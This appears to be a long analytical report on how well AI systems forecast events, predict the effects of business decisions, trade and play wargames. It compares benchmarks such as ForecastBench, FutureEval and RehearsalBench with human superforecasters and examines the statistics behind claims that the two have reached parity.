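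An average of −20 over a set of yes-or-no questions means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the humans did. The logarithm also penalizes overconfidence heavily. If the humans give an event a 50% chance, the bots give it 1% and it happens, the bots lose 391 points, which lowers their average over a hundred questions by almost 4 points.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests forecasts of events that have not yet happened when the forecasts are due, so no model can pass by remembering the answers. A program generates dataset questions from public records on subjects such as share prices, interest rates and armed conflict. One question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. For each dataset question, forecasters give separate probabilities for dates between a week and ten years away.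 For market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, forecasters give only the probability that the event will happen.

The benchmark's human baseline is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who worked on a set of 200 questions in July 2024. Members of the public answered the same set. The leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, were only about as accurate as the public's median forecast, even when they had access to news and, on market questions, a human crowd's forecast. The superforecasters were significantly more accurate than the best model (p < 0.001).

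In October 2025 the benchmark opened to outside teams, which could use any tools they liked. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by January the superforecasters' lead had shrunk to 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. They projected parity for November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

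xAI, one of the two best outside teams, gave its Grok model the question, web search and a programming tool, asked for eight forecasts and averaged them. The other, the company Cassi, built a longer procedure that splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material, collects forecasts from several models and has another model work through their reasoning before giving a final forecast. On market questions, Cassi's system then compares its forecast with the market price, and if the two differ a lot, a model can revise the forecast. That last step improved the score by nearly 0.01 Brier points, more than half the remaining gap.

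AI systems have likely matched superforecasters sooner than projected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The institute was responding to Alexander (2026), who had taken trading profits as a sign that AI forecasters had overtaken people in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Cassi's system did best, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap in the same direction at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

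AI systems had caught up on dataset questions in May. That was less surprising than the later result on market questions, since dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. In July, Cassi's system also became the first named system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The institute considers these the better test of human-like forecasting because they often concern one-off events, though some do not, including two of its own examples, whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

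The institute wrote that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and that the comparison with 2024 relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it by early December.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

FutureEval gives people and bots the same questions at the same time, so comparing them doesn't require extrapolation. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter (Metaculus, 2026). Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on Metaculus, answered 99 of them.

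The professionals had three days for each question. They could see one another's forecasts and argue in the comments, so they were closer to a working team than the superforecasters of 2024 were. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half, and Metaculus kept the professionals' forecasts private so the bots could not copy them. Metaculus then pooled each side's answers, using the median for yes-or-no questions and an average for numerical ones.

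It chose the ten members of the bot team by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer. The best ten of 173 bots on any set of questions will include some lucky ones, and choosing the team on separate questions keeps that luck out of the comparison with the professionals.

For the latest season, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported an almost even result:

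| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% range | Clear human win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from p = 0.935) | No |

The bots showed no progress over the first four seasons and did worst in the fourth. Their score then rose by almost 19 points in under a year. The ranges for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so the evidence that the bots improved is much stronger than the evidence that they equal the professionals.

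Both the models and the scaffolds changed in that time. The ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Metaculus also enters simple bots, which search the news, run one fixed prompt five times and combine the answers. The best of these finished 2nd of 96 in Q2 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, when more elaborate scaffolds had overtaken it. More computing per question also seems to help. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one.

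None of this shows which change mattered most. The survey covered 33 features of the bots, and none had a statistically significant link with the score after correction for multiple testing. Students and hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots, so expensive resources were apparently not essential.

### Why a larger team of bots did worse

In summer 2026 Wilson also pooled all 274 bots into one team, which scored −12.08 against the professionals, slightly worse than the ten best bots of 2024 had done.

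The result seems to contradict the usual case for crowds. The median of the bicycle firm's five managers did well because their errors pointed in opposite directions, but a median loses this advantage when most of the errors point the same way. Suppose the professionals and ten strong bots all give an event an 85% chance, and it happens. The ten bots score zero, which is a draw. Adding twenty weaker bots that all forecast 60%, because they missed an important news story, lowers the median to 60% and the score to −35.

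Bots are also likely to make the same errors, because many use similar models and read the same news. In the spring season, 65 of them came from Metaculus and ran the same prompt on different models.

In the spring results, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with no reliable difference between the sizes. Scores fell for teams larger than ten and levelled off at about fifty bots. Metaculus concludes that each extra bot helps less, until the added bots are weak enough to lower the score. It suggests that future tests combine strong bots that complement one another. A bot that is excellent on elections but poor on everything else, for instance, would never make a top ten ranked by total score.

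### Why the best individuals were still human

Professionals took nine of the top ten places in the individual ranking in spring 2026 and six in summer, including the first four. One would expect a more even mix of people and bots if the teams were almost equal.

Part of the explanation is probably that pooling helps the bots more. Each professional could read the others' forecasts and comments before giving a final answer, so each forecast already reflected some of the team's knowledge. The bots worked separately, and their knowledge was combined only when Metaculus calculated the median.

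The ranking uses total points, which penalizes missed questions. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had the fifth-highest average score in spring, at 23.2 points, but came fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Luck also affects the ranking. The leading professional averaged 25.3 points, with a 95% range of about 19 to 32, and the leading bot averaged 20.5, with a range of about 14 to 27. Because these ranges are so wide, the order of individuals is much weaker evidence than the comparison of teams. Still, professionals took the first four places, which would be unlikely if the best bots were really better.

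### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament in which the public and bots compete on the same questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from the company Preseen finished third in spring 2026. On 20 August, with the summer season still running, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. The fall season does not end until 1 January 2027.

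De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind largely because of how much research a bot can do. He writes that a model can do analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He still finds that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability and can't open some web pages that a person can. He compares the Cup to an exhibition match.

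The Metaculus Cup's rankings need particular care because most entrants hardly take part. In a review of its own research, Metaculus (2026) reported that one of its simple bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, which puts it in the top 3%. But only 54 of those people had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 33rd among them, which is below the middle.

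### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Wilson's p-value for summer 2026 was 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points, in either direction, about 94% of the time. It does not mean that the teams are 94% likely to be equal, because a gap this small could also easily appear if one team were slightly better.

A gap of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error, the typical size of the random error in the average, of about 3.2 points. The 95% range extends roughly twice that far on each side of the gap, from −6.6 to 6.1. The summer data therefore rule out a human lead as large as the one in 2025, but they are compatible with either the professionals or the bots being ahead by 6 points.

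The spring gap was larger but measured more precisely, with a range from −4.87 to 2.37. To demonstrate equality, Metaculus would need to set in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole range falls within that limit. With a limit of 5 points, the spring result would just pass and the summer result would fail.

In spring, the professionals were probably better than the bots on the typical question, even though the two averages were nearly the same. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the shared questions. If each question were a fair coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The bots kept the average close by winning many of their questions by larger margins. Whether typical or average performance matters more depends on whether the forecaster's employer suffers more from frequent small errors or from occasional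 large ones.

The same reasoning applies to Cassi's 0.41 on ForecastBench. In addition, many systems enter that benchmark, so the best of them has probably had some luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes one superforecaster's survey response that, given enough evaluations, one system will eventually pass the human mark by chance. FutureEval's separate selection questions protect against this. ForecastBench has weaker protection, although four entries from three different companies reached the same statistical tie, which is hard to attribute to one system's luck.

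### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment has made the most detailed case against the parity claim, though it sells the services of superforecasters and so has an interest in the outcome. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with one set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters in that set worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss a question and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment cites randomized trials from the earlier Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals.

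The first part of this objection is that the difficulty adjustment may not make questions from 2024 and 2026 comparable. Dominus tested one way the adjustment could fail. Forecasters tend to do best against the market when the market is unsure, so a question set with many uncertain prices could make whoever answered it look better than they are. The superforecasters' set gave them almost no such advantage. Correcting for it moved their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favor.

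The adjustment makes the published figures confusing. ForecastBench converts adjusted scores to an index on which higher is better and answering 50% to every question scores about 50. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because the conversion includes the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, which had risen by 37%. Comparing an AI system's August score with the human score from April would therefore exaggerate the humans' lead.

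The baseline also leaves out teamwork and updating, and no statistical adjustment can correct for that. FutureEval addresses much of this problem, because its professionals work on current questions and can talk to one another. The bots still nearly matched them. In July, Good Judgment could still point out that Metaculus's professionals had won every season by a large margin, but the spring analysis, which Wilson published in September, made that argument out of date. However, FutureEval's questions all resolve within months, and its professionals give a forecast within three days instead of following a question for a year. Nobody has yet run the comparison that Good Judgment proposes, with continuing updates and questions nominated by real decision-makers.

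There is some evidence that superforecasters working in their usual way are still hard to beat. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared their forecasts for 16 races, from the day before the election, with prices on the prediction market Polymarket. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 against the market's 0.101, assuming the Democrat won a still-undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. Sixteen races on one night are a small sample, because an error in the national polls would affect them all. No AI system took part. Still, the margin over the market is close to the one superforecasters achieved on ForecastBench two years earlier.

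Superforecasters did not expect AI to catch up this fast. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, their median prediction was that AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028. AI experts predicted 2030 and the public 2033. Many superforecasters added that the milestone would mean little because so many ForecastBench questions concern weather, sport and financial data.

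### Copying the market price

For market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. A system could repeat that price and appear well informed. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, where 1 would be a perfect match. Good Judgment complains that nobody has explored whether the current leaders do the same.

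A month later, Dominus calculated what a forecaster that only copied the price would score. On 11 August 2026, that score was 70.9 on the benchmark's index. ForecastBench runs its own standard models twice, with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Nearly all of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price, and they would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged.

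On this test, 442 of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions did significantly worse than the market. Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown, which slightly overstates the result, because the test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt and somewhat more accurate. On the public leaderboard, 75% of entries scored no better than an entry that copied the older price.

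Cassi's system and the superforecaster median did best against the market, with index scores 5.7 and 4.7 points above the copier's. Both had access to the market price, and one superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right, but copying the price cannot explain why they scored higher than the copier. Luck might explain it, because among 527 forecasters a few will appear to beat the market even if none has any real advantage. The uncorrected p-values are 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters, but neither result is significant after a correction for the number of tests.

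Dominus defends the uncorrected figures by arguing that other people had singled out the superforecasters and Cassi before the analysis began. This argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out in July because of its high score. Most of the questions behind that score were also in the August data. A fair test would use only questions that resolved after July.

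The *Financial Times* tested an AI system, the market and superforecasters on predicting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched but did not beat the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Before a rate cut in September 2025, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI system had dropped below 90%. The sample is small because the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year, and a forecaster who keeps assigning 100% probabilities will eventually be wrong.

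Using a market price is sensible when the goal is an accurate forecast, but it is a problem when a score is supposed to show how well a system would do without one. The bicycle maker can look up the market odds of an interest-rate cut, but not the odds that its largest courier is about to sign with the rival. FutureEval helps here because many of its questions ask for a number, such as the average price of gasoline in April, and have no single market probability to copy. In spring the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions and lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions, though these samples were small.

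### Tests on past events

Waiting for events is slow, so many researchers test models on questions that already have answers. Information about the outcome can leak in and make the test unfair, even when the event came after the model's stated training cutoff. Karger and colleagues point out that these cutoff dates are developers' estimates, and that later stages of training may add newer facts. They also note that developers have a financial incentive to overstate their models' accuracy, and that a fixed set of old questions goes out of date with each new model.

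Search tools can also expose the answer. Suppose a researcher asks in 2026 whether a city banned diesel vans in 2025, and limits the search to pages from 2024. A news site may have since updated a 2024 article, or added a link to a later story with the result in its headline. The wording of a question can reveal information too. A question written in 2026 about whether the ban survived its court case reveals that the city passed a ban and that somebody sued, both of which a forecaster in 2024 would have had to estimate.

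The *Financial Times* test also used past decisions. It had controls on the AI system's knowledge, but any leak that got through would have helped the AI. ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, which is the main reason to trust their results over more impressive results from old questions. However, they can only report on questions that resolve quickly. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, 57 had resolved two years later.

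The questions that take longest to resolve are often the ones an institution most needs answered. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks for which there is little data. It also says that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in its own work, though the sample is small. De Neufville argues that a single probability is hard to act on, whether it comes from a human or an AI. A firm that learns there is a 70% chance of a diesel ban also needs to know why, what would change the figure, and how its options compare if the ban comes. Comparing those options requires forecasts that depend on what the firm decides to do.

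## Predicting the effects of decisions

The bicycle maker's managers are thinking of opening repair depots. To decide, they need to know how many cargo bikes they would sell next year with depots and how many without. A single forecast that they will sell 5,000 doesn't give them that comparison, even if it is accurate. They need the same comparison for every other option, including ones that no firm has tried.

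### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event, or the size of a quantity, if some condition holds. One example is "if the firm opens depots, it will sell 5,900 bikes". Such a forecast can be accurate and still mislead managers who are deciding whether to open depots, because opening them may be a sign of something else that affects sales.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be strong or weak. The firm sells 6,000 bikes if demand is strong and 3,000 if it is weak, and depots add 500 in either case. Good early orders encourage the managers, so they open depots 80% of the time when demand is strong and 20% of the time when it is weak. Average sales are then 5,900 with depots and 3,600 without. The difference is 2,300 bikes, but the depots cause only 500 of them. The other 1,800 arise because the managers open depots more often when demand is strong.

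A strategist needs the causal effect, which is the 500. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives a political example. A bad economy may help the Democrats win an election and then continue into the next year, so a bad economy can be more likely after a Democratic win even if the win doesn't cause it. Forecasting companies have begun to separate the two questions. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to one tool for conditions outside their control and another for their own choices.

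Both kinds of forecast are hard to score because only one of the options is carried out. If the managers decide against depots, nobody learns whether 5,900 was right, and a prediction market would have to refund the bets. If they open depots, they can check the 5,900 against actual sales but can't observe what would have happened without the depots.

Accuracy on ordinary forecasts is a poor substitute for this missing evidence. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested models that predict sales from past figures, which are not language models. When past prices had responded to demand, more data improved the sales forecasts but not the predictions of how changing the price would affect sales. Language models may have a similar gap. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than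 on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions, although it had roughly matched them on ordinary ones.

### Replaying a simulated world

A simulation can show what happens both with and without a decision, because researchers can rerun it with one thing changed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test 24 language models. Its software ran each simulated world to a set point and wrote a report that the models used to make their forecasts. The software then replayed the world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happened in 650 of the replays, its true probability was about 65%, so a forecast of 70% was off by about five percentage points.

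One of the worlds was Freeciv, a strategy game in which five computer-run civilizations compete. The models forecast an event, learned one fact about later turns, and forecast the event again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so often that their second forecasts were, on average, no better than their first. None of them beat a simple rule based only on how often similar events happened in other games.

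Researchers used an epidemic simulator to test causal forecasts, asking models to predict new infections if a quarter, half or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But when predicting infections without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations applied to the same report the models received. Where the researchers could choose a model's reasoning setting, they used the lowest, so these results may understate what the models can do.

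Alexander writes that the earlier failures looked like a misunderstanding of what a conditional question is. A pilot version of the simulation benchmark, also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), provides some evidence against this. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts became much worse when the condition was a real change of government in the game, but hardly changed when the condition was empty, so the conditional wording alone was not the problem, at least for that model and that change.

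### RehearsalBench

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs and use an AI voice bot instead. The staff union then reported rising call volumes, and in August the bank reversed its decision. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) uses this case to introduce a test of whether language models can predict the effects of a change to a company before the company makes it.

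Their simulator imitates a bank's call center. They built it from one bank's call records from 1999 and checked it against later months and a second bank. It generates 14 fictional banks, each with its own costs and problems. The test has two phases:

1. The model reads 26 weeks of management reports, the staff roster, a cost sheet and statements from people such as the finance team. It can pay for more evidence, such as a short pilot. It then chooses a plan, which can combine changes to staffing, opening hours, call routing, automation and training, or keep things as they are.
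2. In a new conversation, the model forecasts the effects of a fixed list of changes, such as deploying an AI voice agent. Every model gets the same list, so the researchers can compare forecasts even when the models chose different plans.

The simulator runs each plan and the unchanged call center on the same sequences of calls. The plan's decision value is its saving relative to making no change:

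decision value = 100 × (cost of no change − cost of plan) / cost of no change.

If making no change would cost $2 million and the plan costs $1.88 million, the decision value is 6%. These costs include wages, the changes themselves and any evidence the model bought. They also include a dollar amount for every repeat call and every caller who gives up for good, so part of the saving is better service rather than cash. A plan that breaches the bank's minimum service level scores zero.

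At one bank, the finance team wanted to cut payroll by 10%. GPT-6 Astra found that nearly 16,000 weekday calls had arrived between 9 p.m. and midnight, when nobody was on duty. It moved existing staff hours to the evenings and morning peaks and declined to promise the payroll cut. Over 13 weeks, the plan was worth $156,683 more than making no change.

Forecast improvement is the percentage by which a model's forecasts beat a baseline that predicts no effect from anything. The nine ranked models, each of which made two attempts per bank, scored as follows:

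| Model | Decision value | Forecast improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.7% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.5% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | between 5.3% and 6.5% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | between 5.3% and 6.5% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 5.3% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.3% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 53% |

The best models' plans were therefore worth 5–7%. The reference for comparison was a computer search that tried 540 plans for each bank, and Astra's plan beat the best of these in half of its runs. There was no comparison with human managers.

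The forecast improvements of 53–77% are less impressive than they sound, because the baseline is weak. Models give a range for each effect. The score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the true effect falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the true effect is 1, the baseline, which predicts an effect of exactly zero, scores 10. A forecaster who answers "between −1 and 1" scores 2, an improvement of 80%, without knowing whether the change helps or hurts.

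Each model's average prediction had the right direction for every effect, but all the models overstated the size of some effects. They predicted that the voice agent would increase repeat calls by about 0.5 percentage points, but the simulated increase was 0.1. Similarly, in Freeciv, the models usually moved forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Exaggerated sales material from vendors may have led the models to overestimate some of the benefits, though Siddiqui and Perera have not tested this by removing the material.

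Siddiqui and Perera tested how far the ranking carries over to real companies by disguising 33 past organizational changes and asking 12 models to forecast their effects. Ranking the models by forecasting skill gave almost the same order as the simulation, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical order) and a 95% range of 0.50 to 0.92. Part of the agreement may come from how well the models judge their own uncertainty. Nobody carried out the models' plans in a real call center, so the 5–7% saving is simulated. It also depends on assumptions about what AI tools do, which can't be derived from 1999 records.

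### Why a better forecaster can choose a worse plan

Forecasting and planning skill are related, since the three best forecasters also chose the three most valuable plans, but better forecasts did not always come with better plans. DeepSeek and Qwen Flash chose plans of equal value, although DeepSeek's forecasts were better (62% against 55%). Luna forecast almost as well as Haiku (59% against 62%), but its plans were worth 0.7%, while Haiku's were worth more than 5%. In 43% of its runs, Luna chose a plan that cost more than making no change. Gemini Flash left operations unchanged in 75% of its runs, mostly at banks where a change would have helped.

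They can come apart because a decision depends on which option looks best, while an accuracy score counts errors on every option. Suppose two forecasters advise the bicycle maker on four ways to raise its yearly profit:

| Option | True effect on profit | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open repair depots | +$60,000 | +$45,000 | +$90,000 |
| Cut the price | +$40,000 | +$55,000 | +$60,000 |
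| Advertise on television | −$50,000 | −$50,000 | −$10,000 |
| Design its own motor | −$80,000 | −$80,000 | −$40,000 |
| Average error | | $7,500 | $32,500 |

Forecaster A is more than four times as accurate as Forecaster B but recommends the price cut, which earns $20,000 less than the depots. A's only errors are on the two best options, and they reverse the order of those two. B is wrong about every option but ranks them correctly.

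The firm would also be disappointed with A's advice, because it would expect $55,000 from the price cut and get $40,000. Choosing the option with the highest forecast generally risks this kind of disappointment, because an overestimate makes an option more likely to rank first.

### The venture tournament

Csaszar and colleagues ran a venture tournament to test whether AI can pick winners from a list. In the fall of 2025, they gave language models and people the same anonymous summaries, about 500 words each, of 30 Kickstarter projects. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders and predicted which would raise more money. The researchers then built a ranking from the model's 870 comparisons.

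On the human side, 346 experienced managers made three comparisons each, which the researchers combined into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or search engines. The rank correlations with the money actually raised were:

| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
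| Managers combined | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |

Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order, and the best investor got 67% right. With only 30 projects, that gap could be luck (p = 0.063), especially as Gemini was the best of about 20 models and the investor the best of three people. The gap between Gemini and the managers is much clearer (p = 0.001). However, the managers made only about 1,040 judgments in total, little more than one per comparison, so their ranking gained little from the averaging that normally makes crowds accurate. GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro were again among the best on a second set of 26 projects, which people did not rank.

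The managers also forecast less accurately than the best investor but chose better projects. The managers' top five raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's top five raised 50% as much. This happened because a few projects raised most of the money. One of them raised $481,926, over a third of the total for all 30, so this comparison may depend on where each side ranked one or two projects.

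Csaszar and colleagues give three reasons to expect AI to have better strategic foresight than people. It can weigh many weak signals at once, it has learned from far more cases than any manager has seen, and it gives more consistent answers. They also give three reasons for doubt. Strategy may depend on new theories about what causes success, which old data can't supply, the probabilities may be unknowable, and much of what good managers know comes from experience that nobody has written down. They conclude that their results support the case for AI for evaluating existing options, but accept that Kickstarter may hardly test the abilities skeptics have in mind.

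Predicting which projects will raise more money leaves out most of the bicycle maker's problem. The forecasters did not have to invent the options, build the product or respond to a competitor, and their predictions did not affect how much a project raised. Correctly predicting that a cargo bike will raise more than a drone does not show that a model can work out how to make the cargo bike sell better. Csaszar and colleagues themselves call for tests in which rivals react and the result depends partly on how well the firm carries out its plans.

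### Profits as evidence

A trader must not only forecast but also decide what to buy, how much to risk and when to sell. One company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but neither claim came with a published trading record.

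FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* describes a test in which the company forecast the finances of every firm in the S&P 500 index in August 2025. It then built a portfolio that bet on the shares it judged most undervalued and against those it judged most overvalued. FutureSearch says that by May 2026 the portfolio's annualized return was 21 percentage points higher than its exposure to the market would explain. No real money was traded, so the test did not show whether the company could have made the trades at the prices it assumed.

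Published live tests have mostly gone badly. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. After 57 days, all six had lost between 16% and 31%. The same models lost about 1% on average on Polymarket, though they traded there for only half as long. Alpha Arena, a series of trading contests, had similar results. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reported that four of six models lost money in the first contest. In a later round with US technology shares, only 6 of 32 results were profitable, according to Awesome Capital's *Wall Street Keeps Testing AI Traders* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report.

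*When Agents Trade* (2025) found that some agents made money in live markets, but none did best across all assets. One agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −39% to +22% depending on which language model it used.

The founders' claims could still be true despite these losses, because the public tests mostly ran general-purpose models with simple scaffolds, while the founders built specialized systems. A model can also forecast fairly well and still lose money. Suppose the market price of a bet is exactly right, and a bot's estimate is sometimes a little too high and sometimes a little too low. The bot buys when its estimate is too high and bets against the event when it is too low, so every trade comes from a mistake. On average, it breaks even before fees and loses money after them. To profit, the bot must use information that the price does not already reflect. *Agentic Forecasting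 with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that did significantly better than a simple baseline overall, but not on the market questions, where the baseline was the market price.

Luck is the other difficulty. If 1,000 people with no skill each make ten fair double-or-nothing bets, one of them will probably win all ten and multiply their money by 1,024. Only that person is likely to talk about it. The correction Dominus applied to the ForecastBench results allows for this kind of luck.

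The same reasoning gives a rough check on the founders' claims. FutureSearch reports a Sharpe ratio (the return above a safe investment, divided by its volatility) of 3.1. Over nine months, roughly 1 unskilled portfolio in 270 would do that well by chance. That is good evidence of skill if the company tried only one portfolio, but weak evidence if this is the best of hundreds that various companies tried. For the Kalshi claim, any strategy of fair bets has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. If the figures are right, luck is an unlikely explanation, so the main uncertainty is whether the figures are right.

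Even a verified profit could come more from speed than from foresight. Alexander suggests that an AI can search hundreds of small markets a week for prices that nobody has corrected. The Kalshi founder said he could not repeat his result because his AI had already taken the easy profits. Such profits also don't show that an AI can predict the effects of its own decisions. A small bet on whether a city will ban diesel vans doesn't change the city's decision, whereas the bicycle maker's depots could lead its rival to start a price war.

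## Wargames and crisis simulations

Wargames are well suited to testing whether AI can anticipate and outplay a rival, because each player faces an opponent who wants their plan to fail. Most published studies instead measure how readily language models escalate a conflict, which is a poor guide to how well they play.

### How a wargame works

The organizers of a wargame write a scenario and divide the players into teams, usually Blue for their own side and Red for the adversary. Each player takes a role, such as defense minister. In each turn, or move, the teams read what has happened, discuss it and submit orders. A control group called the white cell then decides the outcome, a step known as adjudication. For example, if Blue sends a warship to escort a tanker and Red tells its coast guard to block the way, the white cell decides whether the ships collide. It may apply fixed rules, use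 its own judgment or do both before it writes the situation for the next turn. After the game, the players explain their decisions in a debrief.

Some wargames are meant to train people and others to answer a question. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) says that in the second kind, the players' reasons matter as well as their decisions. A game might show, for example, that officials ignore a certain source of intelligence or that working in a team makes them more aggressive.

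Findings like these don't require a correct answer, and most wargames don't have one. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war, so there is no record to check a decision against. Players also disagree about how much to sacrifice for a goal, such as how many sailors' lives to give up to keep an ally's trust. A move that works against a cautious opponent may also be disastrous against a reckless one.

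### What changes when language models play

Wargames are easier to repeat with language models than with human players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) estimates that models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people need months to play dozens. Models can also start each game with no memory of earlier ones, unlike human players.

Repeating a simulation does not remove a bias that every copy of a model shares. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compare this to weighing the same steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Models may also repeat what happened in history instead of responding to the game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

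A language model can also run the white cell. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that the model's language then determines both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world. If Red's model writes that its cyberattack will blind Blue's radar, a copy of the same model acting as judge may rule the attack a success because the plan reads well. Matlin argues that no such game should inform military planning or policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

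Armed forces are already experimenting with AI. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a November 2025 wargame that used AI in every part of the process at once. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and created 30 times more options than human-only teams. Neither figure measures the quality of the options.

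### Security experts and simulated teams

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of AI with experts. It divided 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which a US aircraft carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

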